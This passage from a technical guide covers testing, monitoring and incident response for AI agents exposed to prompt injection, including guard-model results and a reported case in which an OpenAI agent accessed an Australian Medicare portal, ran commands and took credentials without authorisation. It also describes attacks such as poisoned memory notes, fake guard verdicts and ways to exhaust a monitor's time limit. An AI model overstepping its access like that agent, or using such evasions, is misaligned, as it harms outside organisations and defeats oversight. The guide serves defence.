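A regression suite repeats the same cases, so the company can compare which attacks work on each version of the agent. But it only tests attacks that someone has added. Mitra's replayed attacks mostly failed on Gemma 3 even though new ones often succeeded, and AdaptiveVPI's revised pop-ups got past defences that had stopped the standard versions. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) accordingly treats red teaming, in which testers attack their own system, as a process to repeat.

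Fresh attacks have the opposite weakness. If both the agent and the attacker change between two tests, the company can't tell which one caused a change in the result, as Franco's comparison of the Fable models showed. The solution is to run the old and new attacks against the old and new agents. These figures are invented:

| | March's attacks | September's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March's agent | 4% | 9% |
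| September's agent | 3% | 7% |

The full table shows that the new agent resists both sets of attacks better than the old one, and that the attacks have improved. A company that recorded only 4% in March and 7% in September would wrongly conclude that its new agent was weaker. The company is still worse off than in March, but going back to the old agent would make matters worse. To fill in the table, the company has to run September's attacks on the old model before the provider withdraws it.

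"The same attacker" means the same attack software, the same attacking model and the same number of attempts. An adaptive attack can still produce different wording each time, so each cell of the table needs several runs.

### Overfitting to the suite

People who see a test's results tend to adjust the system until it passes. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its system prompt on the same 100 attacks, and every version lets through 5% of attacks in general. If the results were independent, there would be a 53% chance that at least one version let through no more than one of the 100. The company would probably choose that version and record a rate of 1% or less, but the version would probably let through about 5% of the next 100 attacks.

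A practical remedy is to split the test suite in two. Developers can use one part as often as they like, while someone else keeps the other hidden until the company must decide whether to release the change. Each time the developers learn which hidden cases failed, those cases become less useful and the company needs new ones.

Public benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because model developers can train on them. Maple and colleagues therefore show their attacks only to authorised reviewers. This protection is incomplete, because they built the attacks from harmful requests in a public practice set. One tested model, Qwen2.5-7B, also helped generate and select the attacks, so the benchmark may exaggerate that model's weakness.

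### Keeping the judge and the definition of success

A change in scoring can look like a change in the agent. INFUSE scored every run in two ways. A language model judged from the record of the run whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program separately checked for specific traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or an altered password. Averaged over 19 models without added defences, the attack success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the program.

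| Model | Judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The attack success rate fell by more than half from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 when measured by the judge, but by only about a quarter when measured by the program. A company that used the program for the old model and the judge for the new one would overstate the improvement. Whether GPT-5-Nano or Sonnet 4.6 looks safer also depends on the measure.

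Neither measure is simply correct. In 50 of the disagreements, which Nguyen and colleagues inspected, the judge often flagged agents that had begun to follow the attacker but left no trace the program could find, while the program often flagged ordinary commands that resembled an attack. The invoice company could use both measures, counting drafts with the attacker's account number separately from runs in which the agent started to comply.

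Human reviewers found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. That sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the judge would probably do better on typical ones. A majority vote of three models from different developers caught about 95% of the runs that people classed as compromised. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, language-model judges too often labelled safe answers unsafe.

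The judge is a model too, so its version belongs in the inventory. The INFUSE paper lists GPT-4o-mini without a version date. If a company has to replace its judge, it can use the new one to score the stored records of old runs. INFUSE's software supports this.

The limits on each run also have to stay the same. A spending cap cut Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading its 3.2%, which looks like the best result in the benchmark, as evidence that the model resists attacks. A company that raised its agent's budget between tests could see attacks succeed more often even if the model hadn't changed.

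### How many trials are enough

Suppose an upgrade raises the attack success rate from 1% to 3%. In 770 trials of each version, the company should expect about 8 successful attacks on the old version and 23 on the new one, a difference of 15. Chance typically shifts that difference by five or six in either direction, so the expected difference is about 2.8 times the typical shift.

Testers usually call a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed. This requires a difference of 1.96 times the typical error. They also want good odds of detecting a real change, and an extra margin of 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as 80% power. Together these make 2.8, and the number of trials n for each version is approximately

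**n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 1% and 3%, this gives about 765, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 770. Telling 10% from 30% takes only about 62 trials per version, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Rare successes are expensive to measure.

Running the same cases on both versions can reduce the number of cases needed. If every attack that works on the old version also works on the new one, about 390 cases run on both would be enough. The reduction is smaller when some attacks stop working on the new version and others start.

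A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials. After 300 such trials without a success, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a success, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

That may not be reassuring enough. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the company would need about 5,800 trials with no successes.

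These calculations assume independent trials, but test cases are often related. If 770 cases consist of 77 attacks with ten slightly different wordings each, the versions of each attack will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 770 cases provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. The company would need about 2,850 related cases to match 770 independent ones.

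The correction matters for published benchmarks too. INFUSE has 26,220 runs without defences, but they reuse 56 attacks and 40 tasks, with one run for each combination. Average success rates ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical writing task, so a suite with a different mix of tasks could produce a very different average. Maple and colleagues also say they repeatedly transformed a small set of requests, only 24 for each type of harm.

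The figures are even less reliable for adaptive attackers, because their attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. An attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it, even if the average success rate was low. One who keeps sending small variations of a wording that never works will do worse than the 63% figure. A fixed set of trials can help a company compare two versions of its agent, but it can't establish an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who learns.

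Comparing many measures at once makes false alarms more likely. If a company compared 20 separate attack success rates after an update, each at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if nothing had changed. It should choose its most important measures in advance and retest any other surprising result on new cases.

Large tests can be inexpensive. In an earlier release of their data, Nguyen and colleagues recorded about $135 in fees for commercial models, excluding GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. However, they ran the open-weight models on their own hardware. An agent that works through screenshots on a leading model would probably cost more per run.

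### What the benchmarks offer for images and sound

INFUSE suits repeated testing because each run starts in a fresh copy of the same environment, and the researchers have released their code. But its attacks are fixed, hand-written and in English. They arrive through file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output, and none arrives in a picture or a recording.

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to each of eight open-weight models, first plainly and then disguised by a jailbreak. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. The plain requests provide a useful baseline. If a new model gave more unsafe answers to those too, its developer would know that the model had become more permissive in general, not just easier to trick.

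The gap can be misleading on its own. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The benchmark also doesn't yet include margins of error for individual models, so a small change between two versions could be noise.

Version 1.0 leaves out images, sound, agents and multi-turn conversations. According to MLCommons, version 0.5 tested five vision-language models with 400 prompts that combined text and images, and compared the models with a separate safety baseline for such models. A developer who followed only version 1.0 would lose that measurement.

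Text results are a poor substitute for tests with images and audio. *Beyond Text*, a paper on multimodal jailbreaks, reports that models with almost no failures on text failed more than 75% of the time when the attacker altered how the request looked or sounded. Simply converting technical requests from text to audio produced a 25% attack success rate.

A regression suite could copy the design of Derner and Batistič's *Beyond Words*, which sent the same harmful prompts as plain text and as pictures of text, with and without a jailbreak, in seven languages. The pictures succeeded more often, especially in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian and Czech. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a toolbox for testing multimodal jailbreaks and defences against them. Both projects test jailbreaks, but the invoice company is mainly worried about prompt injection.

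The company could adapt the design by putting each of its prompt injections in an email, a clean scan, a creased photograph and, if the agent accepts them, a voice message. It should send all of them through the real harness, so that resizing and compression affect the test as they would an attack, and check the account number in the resulting draft. It should also report a separate rate for each type of input. If 90% of the cases were text and the rest were images, a rise from 1% to 11% on images would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

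## Watching agents in operation

Between rounds of testing, the invoice agent reads thousands of documents that no tester has seen. Live monitoring records the agent's inputs and actions, assesses them as the agent works, and can stop an action before it takes effect.

### From an input to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum describes the harness as a natural place to monitor an agent, because the agent's actions pass through it. For one invoice, the monitor could work like this:

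1. The harness saves the image it passes to the model, the action the model proposes and, later, the tool's reply.
2. It links the action to its source. If the model drafts a payment, the record shows whether the account number appeared in the invoice, on a website, in a saved note or in the company's own records.
3. Fixed rules and guard models score the input, the action or both.
4. The harness allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

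Linking an action to the input that caused it is the least certain step. Everything in the model's input can influence an action, so no log can prove which part caused it. Searching the inputs for an account number the agent used will usually show where the number came from, but not why the agent decided to open a particular website.

Monitors have a longer chain to follow when agents delegate work to one another. Deng and colleagues want monitors to follow the whole chain and record who delegated what. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that reads all messages between the agents, because each agent sees only its own part of the conversation and could miss a coordinated manipulation.

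In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for web agents, an action the guard rejects goes ahead only if a person explicitly authorises it. Otherwise the task ends. The invoice company should likewise treat silence as a refusal. An automatic "proceed" would recreate the problem in AISI's tests, where GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as approval.

### What a text log leaves out

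A text log might record an agent's click as a time, a tool name and a pair of coordinates. An investigator couldn't tell from this what the agent saw or where the click led.

The monitor needs the exact image the model received. The supplier's original file is not enough, because shrinking an image can reveal words that nobody can see at full size. A compressed copy may not be enough either, because compression can destroy a pattern of pixels optimised to manipulate the model. If the model's provider resizes images again on its own servers, the company can't record that version, though it may be able to avoid the extra resizing by sending smaller images. For sound, the company should keep the audio itself, since a transcript leaves out anything the transcription software failed to recognise.

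The page's code matters too, because the screenshots of Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups didn't show where a button led. The monitor should save both the address behind the button and the address the browser reached, because a website can redirect its visitors.

A third set of records comes from the operating system. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool log usually contains only the tool's name, inputs and output, although one call can start several programs. The system's 16 probes record when a program starts, ends or stops another program, when it opens, deletes or renames a file, and when it uses the network. AgentSentinel then links these events in a chain from the agent to the program responsible, so an investigator can trace a suspicious network connection back to the tool call that caused it.

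These records can expose malicious tool code that is never shown to the model, but the probes can't follow a tool that runs on its developer's server. The records also wouldn't reveal that a tool had secretly added a recipient to an email, because the tool would connect to the same mail server as usual. To detect that, the company needs a copy of the sent message.

A hijacked agent might try to stop the tracing, so AgentSentinel's communication protocol has no command for turning it off once it has started.

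### Storage and privacy

If a larger company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitor saves a half-megabyte image for each, the images take up 50 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year. Uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, takes up about 115 megabytes an hour.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise each of an agent's steps in an average of 41 tokens, compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot. Their guard model also worked better when it read past steps as summaries, and it took 11 seconds per step instead of 18. But summaries can't replace screenshots as evidence, because the language model may have left out details that an investigator needs later.

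Deleting images after a month would save money, but a false note in the agent's memory may cause harm after that. If the company has deleted the doctored invoice by then, it can't find out where the note came from. A better rule would be to keep each image for as long as that memory contains a note based on it.

Monitoring also collects information about people who never dealt with the agent. A screenshot of a mailbox can contain other people's messages, and a recorded meeting contains everyone's voice. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem. The company can record only the agent's own windows, restrict who may view the images, and add the archive to the assets in its threat model. Automatically blacking out bank details would protect suppliers but would also remove the evidence of a changed account number.

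### Guards that inspect what the agent reads

A content guard checks the page or image before the agent acts on it, while an action guard checks the step the agent proposes. In the table, the detection rate is the share of attacks or wrong actions that a guard flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The DeAction false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Ning and colleagues report.

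| Guard | What it inspects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD | User's task, screenshot and page text | 99.6% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.35% | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 66% | 14% on screenshots, 4% on embedded images | 1.8 seconds |
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | Proposed action, with the task, screenshot and history | 77% | About 7% | 11.3 seconds |
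| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant | The same | 86% | About 25% | 7.2 seconds |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the guards. They do show how much the cost of a guard can vary.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small guard models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on about 177,000 examples from real websites and simulated platforms such as email and social media. For each page, the models predict whether it contains an injection, where the injection is and what the attacker wants.

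WARD can check a page while the agent is still choosing an action, because it doesn't need the agent's decision. In the tests, the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds to choose, and WARD finished first. That speed required an NVIDIA H200, a costly data-centre processor, checking one page at a time. At 2.3 seconds a page, one processor could check about 37,600 pages a day, so a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need three unless it processed pages in batches.

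The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless pages the guard checks. The figures of 0.20% to 0.35% come from agents doing ordinary tasks on six kinds of website. In another test, Cao and colleagues inserted notices into pages; half of the notices were malicious and half were harmless. The two versions of WARD flagged 14 and 19 of the 1,500 harmless pages, or about 1%. A company whose suppliers' websites are full of banners and pop-ups should expect a rate closer to 1%.

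Instructions on a page can also mislead the guard that reads it. When Cao and colleagues added fake guard verdicts to malicious pages, a version of WARD without special training detected as few as 17% of the attacks in one test. After training on such tricks, both the smaller and larger versions detected all of them. Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups still got past the larger version most of the time. One reason may be that WARD keeps a page's text and the names of its HTML tags, but apparently not the addresses its links lead to.

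WARD may also miss optimised pixels, according to its researchers, because such images contain no readable instruction. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a better chance of catching them. It reports that malicious screenshots tended to have less variation between neighbouring pixels than ordinary web pages, so its guard measures how sharply brightness changes across the image and raises an alarm if the changes are unusually uniform. The guard also runs OCR twice, once on the original and once with the nearly white areas inverted to make pale text easier to read, and searches the text for phrases that ask the reader to click, follow a link, enter a password or ignore earlier instructions.

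SnapGuard detected 53% of the attacks in WebInject, a set of optimised pages, but only 13% of another set of altered screenshots. GPT-4o detected none of the WebInject attacks, but it raised no false alarms on harmless images, whereas SnapGuard flagged one in seven. SnapGuard runs without a graphics processor and takes 1.8 seconds, almost all of it spent on OCR. A company could therefore run it cheaply, but dealing with its alarms might take too much time.

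### Guards that inspect what the agent does

DeAction, a guard that Ning and colleagues built, checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's task. A quick check approves actions that clearly do. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the user's request.

This approach can catch an agent that oversteps even when there is no attacker. In the benchmark, 562 of the 1,000 wrong actions followed an attacker's instructions. The others were harmful or irrelevant steps caused by the agent's own errors, and these were harder for the guard to detect. The guard also sometimes misjudged what a click at given coordinates would do.

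DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant flagged about a quarter of the harmless actions in the benchmark. These false alarms don't necessarily stop the agent, because DeAction explains why it flagged an action and lets the agent propose another, up to three times. In live tests on three agents, it flagged 16% of steps, and the agent ended up with an acceptable action in 78% of those cases.

| Agent | Attack success, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
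|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The false alarms therefore slowed the agent but didn't stop it from completing its work. The guard took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step, and unlike WARD, it can't run in parallel with the agent because it needs the proposed action first. A few seconds' delay is acceptable when processing an invoice, but a voice agent that paused this long before each action would annoy its callers. These attacks also weren't designed to evade DeAction, which did much worse against Zhang and colleagues' adaptive pop-ups.

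AgentSentinel acts even later, while a tool is running. If a program tries to do something sensitive, such as open a protected file, AgentSentinel suspends it. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model decides the rest from a summary of the task and the chain of events. AgentSentinel then resumes or terminates the program, but it doesn't undo anything the tool did before the suspension.

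Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average. With it, AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of cases. This defence rate measures whole tasks, so it isn't comparable with the detection rates in the first table. The paper uses "false positive" for a task in which the system wrongly accepts a malicious operation. Most other papers call that a false negative, so anyone comparing the rates has to swap the labels.

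AgentSentinel saves time by storing approvals for operations, some of which apply to all future tasks. If it identifies an approved program only by its location on the disk, a malicious update could be treated as approved, so the company should clear the stored approvals after every update. AgentSentinel also limits the total time it spends checking each running program, which was 110 seconds in the experiments. After that, it keeps recording the program's operations but no longer stops them. The limit prevents tools from failing because of long delays, but a program that triggers many checks can use up the time and then run unchecked.

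### Why most alarms are false

Even a good guard produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 daily actions come from a hijacked agent, and its guard detects 90% of hijacked actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day, the guard would correctly flag 9 actions and wrongly flag about 1,000.

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
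| Total | 100,000 | About 1,009 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If π is the share of actions that are hijacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

**share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f]**

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm a day and leave the thousand false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions. To demonstrate a rate that low, by the 3 ÷ n rule, the company would need to test about 33,000 harmless actions without a single alarm.

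Reviewing 1,009 alarms a day at two minutes each would take about 34 hours, more than four people could do in eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would soon learn that dismissing an alarm is right 99% of the time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* identifies alert fatigue from false positives as the main recurring failure of AI agents used for cyber defence.

A second guard could check the alarms from the first. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates and made independent mistakes, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But the guards would probably share some mistakes, as would two agents reviewing the same payment. An action guard and a content guard should share fewer mistakes than two content guards, since they inspect different things.

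The company could also restrict human review to actions that can cause harm. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions draft a payment, save a note or contact a new website, and every attack needs at least one of them. If all 10 hijacked actions are in this group, the same guard would raise 9 real alarms and about 20 false ones. A reviewer could properly examine about 29 alarms a day. This works only if the list of potentially harmful actions is complete, and the invoice company's first list left out web browsing.

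Reviewers also need evidence they can judge quickly. An alarm on a payment draft could show the image the model received, the account number in the draft and the number in the company's records, side by side. If one web page triggers 40 alarms, the monitor should present them as one case.

### Detecting a rise in the alarm rate

Most individual alarms are false, but a change in their rate can be informative. A new attack campaign or an unannounced change to the model might raise the share of actions the guard flags from 2% to 5%. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from industrial quality control, usually reveals such a change sooner than weekly alarm counts would.

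CUSUM keeps a running score S. After each action, it compares how likely the result would be at the new rate and at the old one:

**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio)**

An alarm is 2.5 times as likely at a 5% alarm rate as at 2%, so each alarm adds ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = 0.916 to the score. An action without an alarm is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98) = −0.031. The score can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise in the alarm rate. When the score reaches a threshold, the company investigates.

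At the old rate, the average step is 0.02 × 0.916 − 0.98 × 0.031, or about −0.012, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, the average step is about +0.016, so the score takes about 9.21 ÷ 0.016, or roughly 570 actions, to reach the threshold of 9.21.

The threshold is the natural logarithm of 10,000. If the alarm rate stays at 2%, this guarantees an average of at least 10,000 actions before a false signal, which is less than two and a half hours for a company with 100,000 actions a day. The actual average for these rates is roughly a million actions, or ten days. The same company would detect the rise to 5% in about eight minutes. The invoice company, with one observation per invoice and 50,000 invoices a year, would need about four days.

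The calculation assumes that actions trigger alarms independently, but real alarms come in groups. If a supplier adopts a new invoice template that the guard flags, eleven of its invoices in a row are enough to push the score from zero past the threshold. The company could count each supplier or web page only once a day, or replay old records in their original order to find a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false signals.

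Other harmless changes can raise the alarm rate for longer. Suppliers' websites may put up holiday pop-ups, the company may take on many new suppliers at once, or a harness update may alter the images. CUSUM shows only that the old rate no longer fits, so the first step in an investigation is to compare the time of the rise with the inventory of changes. Automatically adopting each new rate as normal would be risky, because if an attacker increased the attacks slowly, they could become part of the baseline.

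The method is also tuned to detect a rise of a particular size. At any alarm rate below about 3.3%, the average step is negative, so a lasting increase from 2% to 3% could go unnoticed for a long time. A second score, designed for a smaller rise, would detect it sooner but would add false signals.

A single targeted attack may not be noticeable in the monitoring data. If the guard catches it, the CUSUM score rises by 0.916, then falls back after about 30 actions without an alarm. If the guard misses it, the score doesn't rise. In the base-rate example, all ten hijacked actions raise the alarm rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. CUSUM could help the company notice a wave of forged invoices, but the account number check still has to catch a single well-made forgery.

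## Responding to incidents and meeting reporting duties

Suppose that on 20 April the account-number check blocks one of the invoice agent's payment drafts. An employee traces the wrong number to a note the agent saved to memory on 3 March after reading a doctored web page. The company introduced the check only on 1 April, so it may already have sent payments based on that note.

### From the alarm to a working agent

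The company's response has six steps:

1. It stops the agent by blocking tool calls in the harness, holding all unapproved drafts and pausing scheduled jobs. Telling the model to stop is not enough, because the model may still be following the attacker.
2. It revokes the agent's passwords, access tokens and browser sessions at the services that issued them. Anyone who copied a token could otherwise keep using it.
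3. It preserves the evidence, including the memory files, the tools' code, the inventory and the images the model received. It also asks the model's developer and the tool suppliers to keep their logs, which they might otherwise delete on a schedule.
4. It searches its other agents for the same note, web page, tool version and credentials.
5. It restores the tools, memory and settings to a known state, and only then issues new credentials.
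6. It revises the assumption that failed, adds the attack to the regression suite and tests the agent again.

The first three steps can conflict. Shutting down a computer may erase evidence in its working memory, so it is often better to disconnect it from the network and copy its state first. But if the agent can still move money, stopping it matters more than keeping a complete record.

The company also needs to recover the money it lost. The agent handles 50,000 invoices a year, so it processed about 4,000 between 3 March and 1 April. An employee can first check payments to the affected supplier, then any others whose account numbers came from the agent's memory, and ask the bank to recall those sent to the wrong account.

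A company can respond faster if it makes some of these decisions in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends naming an executive accountable for the risks from the organisation's own use of AI. That executive could authorise employees to stop the agent without waiting for a meeting. Cyber Daily reports that cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) advise organisations to test their response plans before an incident.

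### Why restoring the model is not enough

Reinstalling the model wouldn't undo the attack, because the doctored page didn't change the model's parameters. The false note would stay in memory, and the agent would read it again in its next session. A different model might ignore the note, but the note would still be in memory, where a later model could read it.

A malicious tool update, like those in the ETUDE experiments, would also remain in place after a change of model. The company therefore has to use its own copy to reinstall the version it reviewed, and check any files that the malicious version wrote.

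To restore the agent's memory, the company needs to know when the compromise began. A backup from 19 April would predate the alarm but still contain the false note. The last clean copy is from 2 March, and restoring it would lose seven weeks of genuine notes. If the harness recorded a source for each note, the company could restore the March copy and add back the later notes it can verify. It should leave out any that the agent derived from the false one, such as a summary of the supplier's "usual" payment details.

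NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* advises organisations to detect and respond to drift from approved configurations. The agent's inventory provides a baseline for detecting that drift.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the model an ordinary research question about spending on skin medicines in Victoria, and nobody had hijacked it.

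Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Reports date the access to either 18 or 19 June because it happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
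| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
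| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia didn't detect it before the email arrived. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government planned to investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

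OpenAI took at least another 29 days to give notice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours.

The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI later corrected the account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of that statement, the model had run commands on the server and retrieved internal files and credentials. An organisation in Services Australia's position should therefore replace any credentials the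 intruder could have reached, without waiting for proof that it took them.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). A notice on 12 August would probably have contained mistakes too, but the agency could have closed the portal about a month sooner.

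The agency contained the incident about five and a half days after the email by taking the portal offline. Repair took longer. On 18 September the agency formed a team to fix the portal's code, and the site was still offline a week later. The minister also asked for the data to move to the government's newer platform, data.gov.au, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. A company that records only one "response time" would miss how long each stage took. Better monitoring shortens detection and a current contact list shortens notification, but neither fixes vulnerable code.

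Some security researchers questioned whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest service that required no login. But OpenAI said in an email, made public later, that the model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through this public interface. The lack of a login explains how the agent reached the server, but running commands on it goes well beyond reading a public page. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs, which could show exactly what the agent did.

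The search for other affected systems also changed the early account of what had happened. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, at least five government websites were known to be involved, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

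That search covers about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025 and costs over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age and The Straits Times. An invoice company's search would be far smaller, but the company would face the same problem if its logs didn't record which agent did what.

OpenAI also revised its failed assumption that its models would answer research questions from published statistics. It now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages, so the limit depends less on how the models behave. By OpenAI's own assessment, its current monitoring would also have detected the Medicare activity and called in staff.

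### Who can see the problem and who can fix it

In the Medicare case, OpenAI developed the model and ran the agent. Responsibility for the invoice agent is more divided, because one company makes the model, others supply the tools, and the invoice company runs the agent.

| Party | What it can see | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model, its answers and the developer's own safety filters | The model, its filters and access to the service |
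| Tool supplier | The tool's source code and any activity on the supplier's servers | The code, future releases and the supplier's servers |
| Deploying organisation | The harness, local tools, memory, permissions and business records | Tool access, local credentials, memory and settings |
| Outside organisation that the agent contacts | Requests arriving at its own systems | Its own vulnerabilities and access controls |

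The invoice company can't monitor the internals of a hosted model because the model runs on the developer's computers. The company receives the model's output but not its parameters or intermediate calculations, and it may get only a summary of the model's written reasoning. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could record those calculations, but it would still need specialists to interpret them.

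The developer, by contrast, receives only the result of a local tool that runs on the invoice company's computer, and that result may look normal even if the tool secretly copied a file. The developer also doesn't know a supplier's correct account number, so a fraudulent draft can look like ordinary work. However, the developer may see the same attack against many customers, which no single customer could see.

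Tool suppliers can withdraw a bad release but may not be able to remove installed copies, as happened with postmark-mcp, so the invoice company itself has to block the tool.

Outsiders sometimes find evidence that the operator has missed or not yet disclosed. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to trace agents that probed several organisations in May and June. Transluce linked the agents to swarms that others had attributed to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said much of the activity overlapped with cases already under review.

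Connections between different companies' agents further complicate the division. The Australian AI Safety Institute made these connections the subject of its first publication, a study by the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The invoice company can prepare by agreeing with its suppliers on a security contact, a notification deadline and how long each side keeps its logs.

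### NIST's guidance

NIST Special Publication 800-137 (2011) defines information security continuous monitoring as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" here means often enough to support those decisions, so the invoice company could compare its inventory every day and run new adaptive attacks every three months.

The publication describes a six-step cycle: define a strategy, establish a programme, implement it, analyse and report the findings, respond to them, and review the programme. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, and private companies can use it voluntarily. It predates AI agents and doesn't specify how to check an agent's memory or the images a model receives.

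NIST has begun work on those newer problems. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on securing AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. The agency has also been developing sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. These projects can help a company choose its controls, but they do not create reporting duties for private businesses.

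Government advice on incident response is also non-binding. In June, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". That is a good reason to set review dates for a threat model, but it does not create a legal deadline.

### EU duties after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties that depend on what a system does and who provides it. A system is "high-risk" if it is used for certain sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

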